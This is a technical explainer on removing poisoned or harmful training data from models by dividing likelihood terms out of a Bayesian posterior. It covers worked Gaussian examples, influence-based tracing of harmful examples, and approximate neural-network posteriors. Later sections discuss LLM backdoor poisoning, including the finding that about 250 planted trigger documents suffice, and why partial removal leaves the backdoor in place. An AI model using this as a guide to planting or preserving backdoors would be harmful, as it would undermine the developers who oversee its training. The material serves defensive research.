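# Removing harmful training data from a model by dividing its posterior

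## The exact rule for dividing data out of a posterior

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it resembles one never trained on certain data, without retraining it in full. It is needed when people withdraw consent for the use of their records, or when developers discover after training that some of the data is harmful, either because an attacker planted it (data poisoning) or because it gives the model a dangerous skill. Retraining without that data would remove its influence, but retraining a large model for every request is too expensive.

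Bayesian statistics offers a possible shortcut for removing data from a model. Each piece of data multiplies a term into the posterior, so dividing by that term should take the piece out again. This works perfectly for some small models. Nobody has the exact posterior for the neural networks that people most want to clean, and this causes much of the difficulty. The exact rule still matters for these networks because it defines the target for every approximate method.

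### From multiplication to division

A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. Bayesian inference keeps a probability distribution over θ instead of one best value. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution before any data. The likelihood is the probability of the data given θ, and each piece of data contributes a likelihood factor to it. The posterior is the prior multiplied by all the likelihood factors, then rescaled so that the total probability is one.

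Now split the training data into the erased data E and the retained data R. If E and R are independent given θ, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | R, E) = p(θ | R) × p(E | θ) / p(E | R).

On the left is the full posterior. The first term on the right is the retained posterior, the one that training on R alone would give, and it is the target of the removal. The term p(E | R) contains no θ, so it only rescales. Rearranging the equation gives the rule

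p(θ | R) ∝ p(θ | R, E) / p(E | θ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, state it in this form, and Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, describe it as Bayes' rule in reverse. The attraction is in what the right-hand side leaves out. The retained data enter only through the posterior, so whoever carries out the removal needs the posterior and the erased data and nothing else, even if the rest of the training set is enormous or gone.

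### Five observations, one of them poisoned

Suppose θ is a single unknown number and every distribution over it is Gaussian. The precision of a Gaussian is the inverse of its variance, so a narrow distribution has high precision. Multiplying Gaussian densities adds their precisions and their precision-weighted means, and dividing subtracts both.

Let the prior have mean 0 and precision 1. Four clean observations equal 1, and one poisoned observation equals 11. Each has precision 1.

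| Distribution for θ | Precision | Precision × mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior from all five observations | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Poison divided out once | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Poison divided out twice | 4 | −7 | −1.75 |
| Poison divided out three times | 3 | −18 | −6 |
| Poison divided out six times | 0 | −51 | none |

The poisoned observation moved the mean from 0.8 to 2.5. Dividing it out gives a mean of 0.8 and a precision of 5, exactly what retraining from the prior on the four clean observations would give. Statisticians use the same operation to predict each observation from all the others, and the formulas in *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation approximations for Gaussian latent variable models* (2014) reproduce this row of the table.

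A second division by the same factor still produces a valid Gaussian, with precision 4 and mean −1.75, but it is the wrong one. Four more divisions bring the precision to zero, and the next makes it negative. The function is then improper, meaning that no scaling can give it a total probability of one.

The usual measure of the wrong Gaussian's error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from a distribution q to a distribution p is the average under q of log(q/p), which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Measured against the retained posterior, the divergence is about 7.2 for the untouched posterior, which still includes the poison, and about 16.3 for the doubly divided one, so in this example removing the poison twice produces a larger error than never removing it.

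### The removed share

The poisoned observation supplied 1 of the posterior's 6 units of precision, so the removed share is one sixth. The removed share is the fraction of the posterior's precision in a given direction that comes from the erased data.

The removed share, s, determines how far a deletion moves the answer. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives the shift from deleting one data point in linear regression. The model's prediction for that point moves by its old error times s/(1 − s). In the example, the error is 2.5 − 11 = −8.5 and the multiplier is one fifth, so the mean moves by −1.7, from 2.5 to 0.8. With a share of one half, the multiplier would be 1. With a share of 0.99, it would be 99 and would also magnify any small mistake in the inputs.

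With many parameters, the share of precision removed differs from one direction to another, which matters particularly for poisoning. Suppose a linear model is trained on data in which an attacker's trigger phrase occurs in a hundred poisoned examples and nowhere else. Only those examples and the prior contribute precision in the direction of the trigger's weight. If each example and the prior contribute one unit, removing the poisoned examples removes 100/101 of the precision in that direction, even though they may be a tiny part of the training set.

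Dividing out data leaves a proper Gaussian only if the removed data's share of the posterior precision is below one in every direction. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, prove an equivalent condition on the eigenvalues of a small matrix. Deleting data that was actually used to form the posterior always meets this condition, because the prior's precision remains even if all the data are removed.

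### When the division is valid

The second deletion in the example failed because the posterior no longer contained the factor. Rawat and colleagues give a similar case, a Bayesian linear regression on five observations. Dividing out all five recovered the prior, but when they divided out a point that had never been in the training data, they got a proper but meaningless posterior. They note that dividing out other such points leaves a precision matrix that no Gaussian can have.

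It is just as easy to remove too little. If the poisoned observation had entered the training set twice, the posterior would have precision 7 and mean about 3.7, and one division would only lower the mean to 2.5. *A Unified Framework for Training-Dataset Aggregation and Exact Machine Unlearning* (2026) covers the general case of two overlapping datasets, where a point that occurs in both carries the sum of its two weights and exact removal means bringing that sum to zero. The factor to divide out must therefore include every copy of the point, with the weight that training gave to each.

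The quotient must also have a finite total. If the posterior is exact and the likelihood factor is nowhere zero, the total is 1/p(E | R), which is finite whenever the model gives the erased data nonzero probability. An improper quotient is therefore good evidence that one of the inputs was wrong, but getting a proper one doesn't show that they were right, as the Gaussian at −1.75 illustrates.

Division also fails where the likelihood of the removed data is zero. For example, observations might be uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown limit θ. A poisoned reading of 11 rules out every limit below 11, so the posterior and the likelihood factor are both zero there, and their ratio is undefined. If the clean readings all lie near 1, most of the retained posterior lies in that region and can be recovered only by retraining.

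The simple rule also assumes that the erased data are independent of the retained data given θ. Time series and spatial models often break this assumption. When each reading depends on the one before it, a reading appears in both its own likelihood factor and its successor's, so dividing by only the first factor leaves some of the reading's influence in the posterior. Dividing instead by the conditional factor p(E | θ, R), the probability of the erased data given both the parameters and the retained data, corrects this.

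Dividing by the ordinary factor instead of the conditional one can change the result a lot. Suppose that, in the example, the errors of the poisoned reading and one clean reading have correlation 0.5. Given that clean reading, the poisoned one contributes a factor with precision 1/3 centred on 21, and the full posterior has mean 2.06. Dividing by this conditional factor again gives a mean of 0.8, with precision 5. Dividing by the ordinary factor, which treats the errors as independent, gives a mean of 0.

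Computing conditional factors one at a time is slow because each needs its own matrix inversion. In *Efficient leave-one-out cross-validation for Bayesian non-factorized … models*, Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2018) avoid these repeated inversions for Gaussian observations by computing every conditional mean and variance from a single inverse of the full covariance matrix.

The last condition, having the exact posterior, is the hardest to meet. Only approximations are available for a neural network, and with those even a finite total is no longer guaranteed.

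### Why this quotient and no other

The derivation shows that division recovers the retained posterior, but it doesn't rule out other, equally justified rules for deletion. In *Coherent Information Deletion*, Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) prove in two ways that there are none.

The first builds on a result that the statistician Arnold Zellner published in 1988. Zellner treated inference as information processing and found that Bayes' rule is the only way to turn a prior and data into a posterior with no loss of information. Montcho and colleagues run the same accounting backwards. For any candidate distribution q(θ) that might replace the posterior after a deletion, they define the information loss as the average, under q, of

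log [ q(θ) × p(E | θ, R) × p(R) ] − log [ p(θ | R, E) × p(R, E) ].

The first bracket contains the candidate q, the conditional factor of the erased data, and the overall probability of the retained data. The second contains the full posterior and the overall probability of all the data. The difference between the brackets simplifies to the KL divergence from q to the retained posterior. This divergence is zero only when q equals the retained posterior, so the quotient is the only deletion rule that loses no information.

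The criterion seems to assume its own answer, since a divergence from the retained posterior must be smallest at the retained posterior itself. The theorem is more useful for measuring how far an imperfect deletion falls short. Any distribution proposed as the cleaned posterior has a definite information loss, and the figures of 7.2 and 16.3 above are two examples.

The second route assumes less about how to measure loss. It applies to a wider kind of updating that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, worked out for cases where nobody can write down a believable likelihood. In place of the likelihood they use a loss, a number for how badly given parameters fit a piece of data. The updated distribution is proportional to

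prior × exp(−w × loss),

where w sets how heavily the data count against the prior. With the negative logarithm of the likelihood as the loss, and w = 1, this is ordinary Bayes. Bissiri and colleagues required that learning from two pieces of data in turn give the same result as learning from both together. Within a broad class of penalties for moving away from the prior, they showed that only the KL divergence satisfies this requirement.

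Montcho and colleagues place a corresponding requirement on deletion, that removing two pieces of data in two steps must give the same result as removing them at once. In the example, removing one clean observation moves the mean from 2.5 to 2.8, and then removing the poison moves it to 0.75. Removing both at once also gives 0.75. To find the general implication, they consider a parameter with only two possible values. Coherence then requires the derivative of the penalty to turn products into sums, which only a logarithm does, and a logarithmic derivative again gives the KL divergence. The resulting deletion rule multiplies the current distribution by exp(+w × loss on the erased data), which recovers exactly the distribution that the retained data alone would have produced.

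Coherence alone does not determine w, so Montcho and colleagues also require that deleting what was just learned lead back to the starting point. This holds only if deletion uses the same w as learning did. Someone who learned with w = 1 and deletes with w = 2 follows a coherent rule, but in the example gets a mean of −1.75, the same wrong answer as deleting twice. A test of coherence would therefore not detect this error.

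### Losses that are averages

The extension to losses matters because neural-network training minimises a loss. When the total loss is a sum over training examples, each example has its own term, so the independence condition is met. Much training software instead minimises the average loss, which divides each term by the number of examples, and the calculation must account for that factor.

Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, separately prove that removal is exact in this case. They start from a distribution proportional to prior × exp(−average loss / λ), where λ acts as an inverse weight. To delete data, they find the distribution that maximizes expected loss on the erased data, minus a penalty on its KL divergence from the full posterior. The penalty keeps the new distribution close to the original. With the right penalty,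 the solution is exactly the retained posterior, and the calculation doesn't use the retained data.

When the loss is averaged over n examples, each example has weight 1/(nλ). Dividing some examples out of the posterior leaves the weights of the others unchanged, but retraining on the smaller set with the old λ raises them. Division and retraining agree only if retraining multiplies λ by the ratio of the old number of examples to the new. In the five-observation example, with half the squared error as the loss, λ = 1/5 gives every observation weight 1. Retraining on the four clean observations with λ = 1/5 gives precision 6 and mean 0.83. With λ = 1/4, it gives precision 5 and mean 0.8, which matches the division. An engineer who compared a correct deletion with a model retrained using the old λ could wrongly conclude that the deletion had failed.

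### Models that allow exact removal

Exact division is practical wherever a computer can store the whole posterior. Nguyen and colleagues give two such cases. In the first, the parameters can take only a limited number of values, so the posterior is a list of probabilities that can be divided entry by entry. In the second, the prior is conjugate, meaning that it keeps its mathematical form when multiplied by the likelihood factors, as the Gaussian did above. Nickl and colleagues state the second case as a theorem about exponential families, a large group of standard distributions that includes the Gaussian. Each of these distributions has a set of natural parameters (for a Gaussian, precision × mean and minus half the precision), and deleting data subtracts the data's natural parameters from the posterior's.

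Dividing out data often only requires changing a count. The posterior for a coin's bias depends on the numbers of heads and tails, so deleting a toss lowers one of them by one. Deletion can also make a posterior narrower. With a flat prior, ten heads and one tail give a posterior variance of 0.0093. Deleting the tail reduces it to 0.0059, because that toss was the source of much of the uncertainty.

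Nguyen and colleagues list exact unlearning methods for the naive Bayes classifier (which sorts items by counting their features), linear regression, k-means clustering and item-item collaborative filtering, a method behind product recommendations. The last two have no posterior in their usual form, so exact unlearning for them means matching a retrained model and involves no division.

The case closest to present-day AI is a linear model on top of a large network. Developers often leave a pretrained network (the backbone) unchanged and train only a small final layer (the head) on its features, the list of numbers it computes from each input. If the head is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, it depends on the training data only through two matrices. One sums the products of the features with each other, and the other sums the products of the features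 with the labels. Quan and colleagues delete an example by subtracting its contribution from both. The penalty in ridge regression can be read as a Gaussian prior, so the subtraction yields the entire retained posterior, with zero KL divergence from the posterior that retraining would give. In this family, a valid deletion never narrows the posterior.

They tested the method on three image datasets and one of short social-media messages, with 768 features per input. On all four, the heads matched central retraining up to rounding error. They measured the effect of rounding only on the handwriting dataset, where the relative difference in the weights was about one part in a billion when the server kept its sums in 64-bit arithmetic, and between one part in ten thousand and five parts in a thousand in 32-bit arithmetic. Even an exact rule therefore depends on careful subtraction and on reproducing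 the erased example's features exactly as they were at training time. Quan and colleagues advise storing those features if the backbone has any randomness.

The guarantee covers only the head. If the poisoned examples also helped train the backbone, they still influence its features after their influence on the head is removed. Quan and colleagues leave that problem open.

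## Deciding which training data to remove

Every version of the division rule requires a specified set of data to erase. When someone withdraws consent, the request identifies the records. Developers rarely have such a list for poisoned or dangerous data. An attacker can hide a few documents among millions, and the developer may learn of them only when the model misbehaves. Filtering the training data for harmful content is not enough, because Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful data can pass a safety screen. The alternative is to trace the bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it.

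### From failures to training examples

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, use the division rule itself to find the examples. They begin with a failure set F, a collection of cases that the trained model got wrong, each paired with the right answer. Let D be all the training data and C a group of suspects within it. The harm done by C is

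r(C) = log p(F | D without C) − log p(F | D),

which is how much more probable the right answers would become if C were gone.

Computing this directly would take a new posterior for every possible group, and 3,000 training examples have 2^3000 subsets. Tanno and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They first replace the posterior without C by the quotient from Bayes' rule, which turns the harm into

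r(C) = log E[1/p(C | θ)] under p(θ | D, F) − log E[1/p(C | θ)] under p(θ | D),

where E[ ] is an average over the parameters. The formula needs only two posteriors, the existing one and one updated on the failures, and the same two serve for every group of suspects. They then approximate each term to first order, which gives every training example z a score of its own:

score(z) = E[log p(z | θ)] under p(θ | D) − E[log p(z | θ)] under p(θ | D, F).

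An example's score is how much its log likelihood falls when the model learns the right answers. A large fall means the example was evidence against those answers. Under this approximation, a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so the worst group of 1,000 examples is the 1,000 with the highest scores.

The posterior mean for the five observations in the previous section is 2.5. Suppose the model fails on a new reading of 1. Updating on that reading lowers the mean to 2.29. The poisoned observation at 11 gets a score of 1.83, and each clean observation gets −0.31. The exact values of r are 0.93 and −0.40, so the approximation roughly doubles the apparent harm of the poison but still ranks the observations correctly. The scores are therefore safer for ranking observations than for predicting how much a deletion will help.

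The ranking can be wrong if the failure set contains errors. If someone had wrongly recorded a reading of 5 as the right answer, the poison would score −2.98 and each clean observation 0.59. Tanno and colleagues' algorithm deletes every example with a positive score, so it would delete all four clean observations and keep the poison, leaving a posterior with mean 5.5.

A neural network has no exact posterior to update, so Tanno and colleagues use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for teaching a network a new task without losing the old ones. EWC fits the network to the failures while penalising changes to the weights, most heavily for the weights that matter most to the original predictions. A single run of this optimisation gives new weights, and each training example's score is its log likelihood under the old weights minus its log likelihood under the new ones.

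### Influence functions as a special case

Statisticians have had a tool for this job since the 1970s. An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Tanno and colleagues recover it from their score with two simplifications. They replace the posterior by the single best setting of the weights, θ̂, and they replace the full update on the failures by one step:

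θ̂ + H⁻¹ ∇log p(F | θ̂).

The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to fit the failures better. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, or an approximation to it. The inverse makes the step longer in directions that the training data leave loosely determined. To first order, the score becomes

score(z) ≈ −∇log p(F | θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z | θ̂),

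which is the usual influence function with its sign reversed. An example scores high when it pulls the weights the opposite way from the failures. In the five-observation example, the failure pulls with strength −1.5, the poison with 8.5, and H is 6, so the poison scores 2.13. Each clean observation scores −0.38.

EWC should be more accurate than the influence function because it runs the optimisation to the end instead of stopping after one step. Tanno and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice.

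### Corrupted data and harmful data

They trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits reduced to 3,000 training images, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both datasets contained known corruptions. After training, they split the misclassified test images in half. They used one half as the failure set for scoring and the other to test whether a repair also fixed failures outside that set. To evaluate which examples were chosen separately from how they were deleted, they fine-tuned each model on the remaining data.

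The first experiment used images with labels swapped between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cat and dog. The EWC score found the mislabelled images sooner than the influence function. Removing the images with the highest EWC scores also corrected the most held-out failures, without reducing accuracy on images the model already classified correctly. On MNIST, once about 1,000 images had been removed, every scoring method did better than fine-tuning on data with all the wrong labels removed.

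Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the images in four classes, about 12% of the training set. Few of these images were among the EWC score's top 1,000 on MNIST or top 20,000 on CIFAR-10, so the score was poor at finding corrupted images. Yet removing the top-scoring images repaired the failures better than any other selection, while removing all the noisy images hardly helped. Many of the top-scoring images were unaltered but ambiguous, including badly formed digits and close-up views of vehicles.

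The last experiment used deliberately poisoned images. The researchers altered images to fool other classifiers, then labeled them with those classifiers' wrong predictions. Removing all the poisoned images helped considerably this time, but most of the scoring methods still did much better.

A dataset therefore has no single harmful set. The examples that an attacker planted form one set, and the examples whose removal best corrects a given failure form another, which changes with the failure. Recovering the model that would have existed without the attack requires removing the planted examples, even if some of them are harmless. If the goal is only to stop the failures, removing the highest-scoring examples may be better, but dividing them out leads to a different retained posterior. Anyone judging a removal needs to know which goal it was meant to achieve.

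The results also require removing much of the data. On MNIST, 1,000 images are a third of the training set. Tanno and colleagues also assume that bad data caused the failures. A poor optimum or an unsuitable model can cause failures too, and the method would still produce a ranked list of suspect examples in those cases.

### Influence without an inverse Hessian

Influence functions require the inverse of the Hessian, which makes them harder to use as networks grow. The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, and it usually has no inverse because some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inverse by using a distribution over the weights instead.

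Give each training example's loss ℓᵢ a weight βᵢ, so that the posterior is proportional to prior × exp(−Σ βᵢℓᵢ). Ordinary training sets every βᵢ to 1, and dividing an example out sets its βᵢ to 0. The Bayesian influence function is the rate at which the posterior average of some quantity φ changes with βᵢ, measured at βᵢ = 1. Differentiating the average gives

influence of example i on φ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ),

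where the covariance is taken over the posterior. If φ is the loss on a failure, a negative covariance means that weights which fit the training example well tend to fit the failure badly, so removing the example should help. In the five-observation example the covariance is −2.11 for the poison and 0.39 for each clean observation. These values are close to the influence function's, as they should be: Kreer and colleagues show that the influence function is the leading term of the covariance whenever the Hessian has an inverse.

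Nobody can sample the whole posterior of a large network, so researchers sample only the region around the trained weights. They repeatedly take training steps with added random noise, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards their starting point. At each sampled setting of the weights, they record the loss on every training example and every test case. They then compute the covariance between each training example's loss and each test case's loss.

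To check the predictions, Kreer and colleagues retrained a small CIFAR-10 classifier on 100 random subsets of its data and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian, and slightly better on small datasets. But the results varied substantially with the random seed. The researchers conclude that either this kind of test is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of single examples.

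The evidence for the method is weaker on language models. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked words to their translations and numerals to their spellings. These links are plausible, but they don't show what would happen if the data were removed. The test that did involve retraining used a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The average correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.11 for the Bayesian method, even after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a plain comparison of gradients. Kreer and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's posterior, and expect better samplers to close the gap.

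The method's clearest advantage is speed. In Kreer and colleagues' comparison, it ran about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, though for only 400 training sequences and 18 test cases. In their ICLR 2026 slides, they list its current limits as about 50 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and about 3 billion parameters.

Dropping the curvature makes much larger searches possible. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of a network. Eight graphics processors took about an hour to process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public dataset for fine-tuning language models. They tested the method on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. For each model, they collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming,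 then ranked 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure program outranked a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%.

Even an imperfect ranking can be useful. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of the Tulu 3 dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then trained models from three families on the rest. An automated attack on the models' safeguards succeeded up to 22% less often than after training on the full dataset, a better result than when a language model chose which examples to remove. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, which a content filter would probably miss. The experiment supports this way of choosing examples,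 but it doesn't test whether their influence can be removed after training, because the models were trained on data that had already been filtered.

### Examples that the search misses

If the erased set omits a harmful example, that example's likelihood factor stays in the posterior, even if the division is exact. When most of the poisoned examples are removed, the few that remain can still matter a great deal for a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase.

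In the linear model from the previous section, each of the hundred poisoned examples contributes one unit of precision in the direction of the trigger's weight, and so does the prior. With a prior mean of zero, training moves that weight to 100/101 of the value the attacker wants, or 99%. If a search finds 90 of the poisoned examples, dividing them out perfectly still leaves the weight at 10/11 of the attacker's value, or 91%, because ten remain. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they don't move the weight back toward zero, however many there are.

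Experiments on language models also found that the amount of clean data made little difference to whether poisoning worked. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

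A search doesn't always have to find every planted document. If an attacker plants 250 documents and a perfect removal takes out 150, the remaining 100 is a number that was too small for the attack to work in these experiments. But if the attacker plants 2,500, the search would have to find 2,400 to leave 100. Finding 2,250 would still leave 250, which is known to be enough for the attack to work.

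Finding such a high proportion is difficult when the poison is so rare. If 250 poisoned documents were mixed with a million clean ones, and a ranking separated them as well as in Reddy and colleagues' best result, about 135,000 clean documents would still outrank each poisoned one on average. A method that starts from failures also needs examples of the failure, and because a backdoor is designed to stay hidden in ordinary tests, there may be none without the trigger.

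Even a complete list of the harmful data may not be enough, because the retained data can carry the same information. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, deleted more and more profane comments from the training data of a toxicity classifier. The classifier still recognised profane comments as toxic until about 80% of those in the training data were gone. Even when the Bayesian rule works exactly as intended, it gives the posterior that the remaining data support. If those data also teach a dangerous skill, a model retrained without the erased data would have the skill too. The remedy is to widen the erased set or train against the skill directly.

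Allouah and colleagues also found that some examples matter much more than others. To halve a classifier's accuracy on cats, they had to delete 80% of the cat pictures when choosing at random, but only 50% when they started with those most unlike the other classes. Their method can only rank unwanted data that someone has already identified. It also leaves some of that data in place, which is acceptable when the goal is to weaken a general tendency. It is risky when the goal is to remove a backdoor, because a few hundred documents can sustain one.

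### Good examples removed by mistake

The opposite error is to remove examples that the model needs. The calculation gives no sign of this mistake, because exactly dividing out any example that was part of the training data still gives a proper posterior.

The harm from removing clean data along with the poison depends on how much of the remaining data supports the same conclusion. In the five-observation example, removing the poison and two clean observations gives a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.33, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for removing the poison alone. Leaving the poison in keeps the mean at 2.5. Removing too much is much better than removing too little here because the clean observations repeat one another.

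That advice fails for the toxicity classifier because the profane comments also helped it recognise toxic comments that contained no profanity. Allouah and colleagues could delete about 60% of the profane comments with almost no loss of performance on the other comments, but performance dropped sharply when they deleted them all. Removing dangerous knowledge is likely to pose the same problem when the documents that teach it also teach ordinary chemistry or computer security.

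Tanno and colleagues' held-out failures offer a practical way to set the cutoff. One can remove the top-scoring examples in batches and, after each batch, measure accuracy on failures not used in the scoring and on cases the model used to get right. Removal stops when accuracy on the failures no longer improves or accuracy on the other cases begins to fall. Each batch also increases the removed share s, and with it the multiplier s/(1 − s), which magnifies small errors in the inputs. Removing too many examples would therefore do little damage if the division were exact, but can harm the model when the posterior is approximate.

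## Dividing an approximate posterior of a neural network

Dividing data out of a neural network has to start from an approximation to its exact posterior. One option is a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak, with the curvature there as its precision. Another is variational inference, which takes a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, and finds the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Sampling methods produce a list of parameter settings drawn from the posterior, but no formula for it.

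Running the network on the erased data gives their exact likelihood, p(E | θ), for any θ, so only the numerator of the division, the posterior, is approximate.

### Where the error goes

Call the approximate posterior q(θ). Using Bayes' rule to rewrite the likelihood factor gives

q(θ) / p(E | θ) ∝ p(θ | R) × [ q(θ) / p(θ | R, E) ].

The quotient is the retained posterior multiplied by the relative error of the approximation q, so division leaves that error unchanged at every θ but changes where it matters. Fitting makes q accurate where the full posterior is high, but the retained posterior may be high somewhere else. In that region, q could be wrong by a factor of a million without visibly affecting the original model's predictions.

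If the term in brackets grows fast enough in the tails, the quotient is improper. Rawat and colleagues warn that even a proper quotient may be far from the retained posterior. Montcho and colleagues conclude that a more accurate full posterior should give a better deletion.

### A failure in one dimension

Rawat and colleagues give an example with a single parameter. The prior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²), which has peaks near −0.87 and 0.87 and a dip at zero. Two observations contribute the factors exp(−(θ+1)²) and exp(−(θ−1)²), which are Gaussians with precision 2, centred at −1 and 1. Multiplying the prior by both factors gives a full posterior proportional to exp(−θ⁴ − 0.5θ²). Its peak is at zero and its curvature there is 1, so the Laplace approximation is proportional to exp(−0.5θ²).

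Suppose the observation at −1 is poisoned. Dividing out its factor subtracts 2 from the Gaussian's precision of 1. The result has precision −1 and grows without limit in both directions. The removed share is 2, although it is always below 1 for an exact Gaussian posterior.

The true retained posterior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 0.5θ² + 2θ). It is proper and has a single peak near θ = 0.90, where its precision is about 8.7. The Laplace approximation is off by a factor of exp(θ⁴). This is an error of under 1% within 0.3 of zero, where the full posterior peaks, but the factor is nearly two at θ = 0.90 and nearly nine million at θ = 2.

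The prior causes the problem. The Laplace approximation replaces the prior and each likelihood factor with a simple function, called a site, and the precision of the approximate posterior is the sum of the sites' precisions. The prior dips at zero, so its site there has a precision of −3.

| Site | Before removal, at θ = 0 | After division, at θ = 0 | After refitting, at θ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
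| Prior | −3 | −3 | 6.7 |
| Poisoned observation | 2 | removed | removed |
| Clean observation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total precision | 1 | −1 | 8.7 |

The prior itself is the same function before and after the removal. Its site is a local description, though, and once the poison is gone the description at zero is of the wrong place. Refitting the site at 0.90 changes its precision from −3 to 6.7 and repairs the answer. (Negative site precisions also cause trouble in algorithms that update sites one at a time, the subject of the next section.)

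### Laplace division with a tuning constant

For a neural network, Rawat and colleagues don't divide at the old peak. They look for a new one, by maximising

−log p(E | θ) + log q(θ).

The first term rewards weights that make the erased data improbable, and the second rewards weights close to the old posterior. The new precision is the old precision minus the curvature that the erased data contribute at the new peak. Because the two curvatures are evaluated at different weights, the difference can still be negative.

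The search can also diverge, because a flexible network can push the likelihood of the erased data towards zero, and the first term then grows without limit. The remedy is to multiply the second term by a constant, which holds the weights closer to where they started. But any constant other than 1 departs from Bayes' rule, and the result then depends on which constant is chosen.

In the quartic example, the location of the new peak depends strongly on the constant. With a constant of 2 or less, the objective has no maximum. A constant of 3 puts the peak at 2, a constant of 5 at 0.67, and a constant of 10 at 0.25. Putting the peak at the correct value of 0.90 requires a constant of about 4.2, and finding that constant requires already knowing the retained posterior.

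### The evidence upper bound

Nguyen and colleagues built their variational method on a single objective. Suppose first that the exact full posterior is available, and let u(θ) be a candidate for the cleaned posterior. They minimise

U = average under u of log p(E | θ) + KL( u ‖ p(θ | R, E) ).

As in Bermudez and colleagues' rule, one term favours making the erased data improbable and the other keeps the candidate near the full posterior. Rearranging shows that the weighting of the two terms isn't arbitrary:

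U = log p(E | R) + KL( u ‖ p(θ | R) ).

The log evidence for the erased data, log p(E | R), is fixed, so minimising U also minimises the divergence from the retained posterior. U is never lower than this log evidence, so Nguyen and colleagues call U the evidence upper bound. They also prove that the divergence between two models' predictions is at most the divergence between their parameter distributions, so a removal that gets close to the retained posterior must also get close to the retrained model's predictions.

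In practice the approximation q has to stand in for the exact full posterior, so the best candidate is the quotient q(θ) / p(E | θ), which has all the error described above. Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why q is least reliable in its tails. Variational inference penalises q for being high where the posterior is low, but hardly penalises it for being low where the posterior is high, so q tends to be too narrow. The fitting procedure also uses random samples from q, few of which fall where q is small.

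### Two repairs

Their first repair is an adjusted likelihood with a threshold λ between 0 and 1. Where q(θ) is more than λ times its maximum, they use the real likelihood factor. Everywhere else they replace the factor with 1, so division changes nothing there. Setting λ = 1 removes no data, and setting λ = 0 gives the original likelihood.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated the shape parameter of a gamma distribution from 20 samples and then erased the five smallest. With λ = 0.001, the result was close to the posterior from retraining, but with λ = 0, much of the probability moved to very large values of the parameter.

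The second repair reverses the KL divergence, measuring it from the quotient to the candidate. Minimising this divergence forces the candidate to cover every region where the quotient is high, so the candidate tends to be too wide instead of too narrow. The method draws samples from the old posterior and weights each by 1 / p(E | θ). Since samples from the tails are rare, the tails mostly don't affect the result, even without a threshold.

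Both repairs gain stability by limiting removal where the full posterior is low. For a backdoor, the clean answer may be in that region. In the earlier linear model with a hundred poisoned examples, if the attacker wants the trigger's weight to be 1, the full posterior has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.10, while the retained posterior is the prior, centred at 0. At 0, the full posterior is about 3 × 10⁻²² of its maximum, so any larger λ blocks removal at the value the cleaned weight should take. The reversed divergence also fails, because 0 is ten standard deviations from the full posterior's mean and no realistic number of samples will include it. In this model the posterior is exactly Gaussian, and plain division would have given the right answer.

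Nguyen and colleagues recognise that their methods depend on how far the retained posterior is from the full one, especially where q is small. They expect this distance to be modest in practice, because erased sets are usually small and real datasets contain redundant data. The second reason does not apply to poisoned data with a unique trigger.

### Tests on small models

Nguyen and colleagues compared each cleaned posterior with one obtained by retraining with variational inference on the retained data. Their first test used an artificial dataset with two classes of points, and most of the erased points came from one class. With λ = 0, minimising the upper bound made the model assign the region of the erased points to the opposite class. A threshold of λ = 10⁻⁹ prevented this. Minimising the reversed divergence worked well with no threshold.

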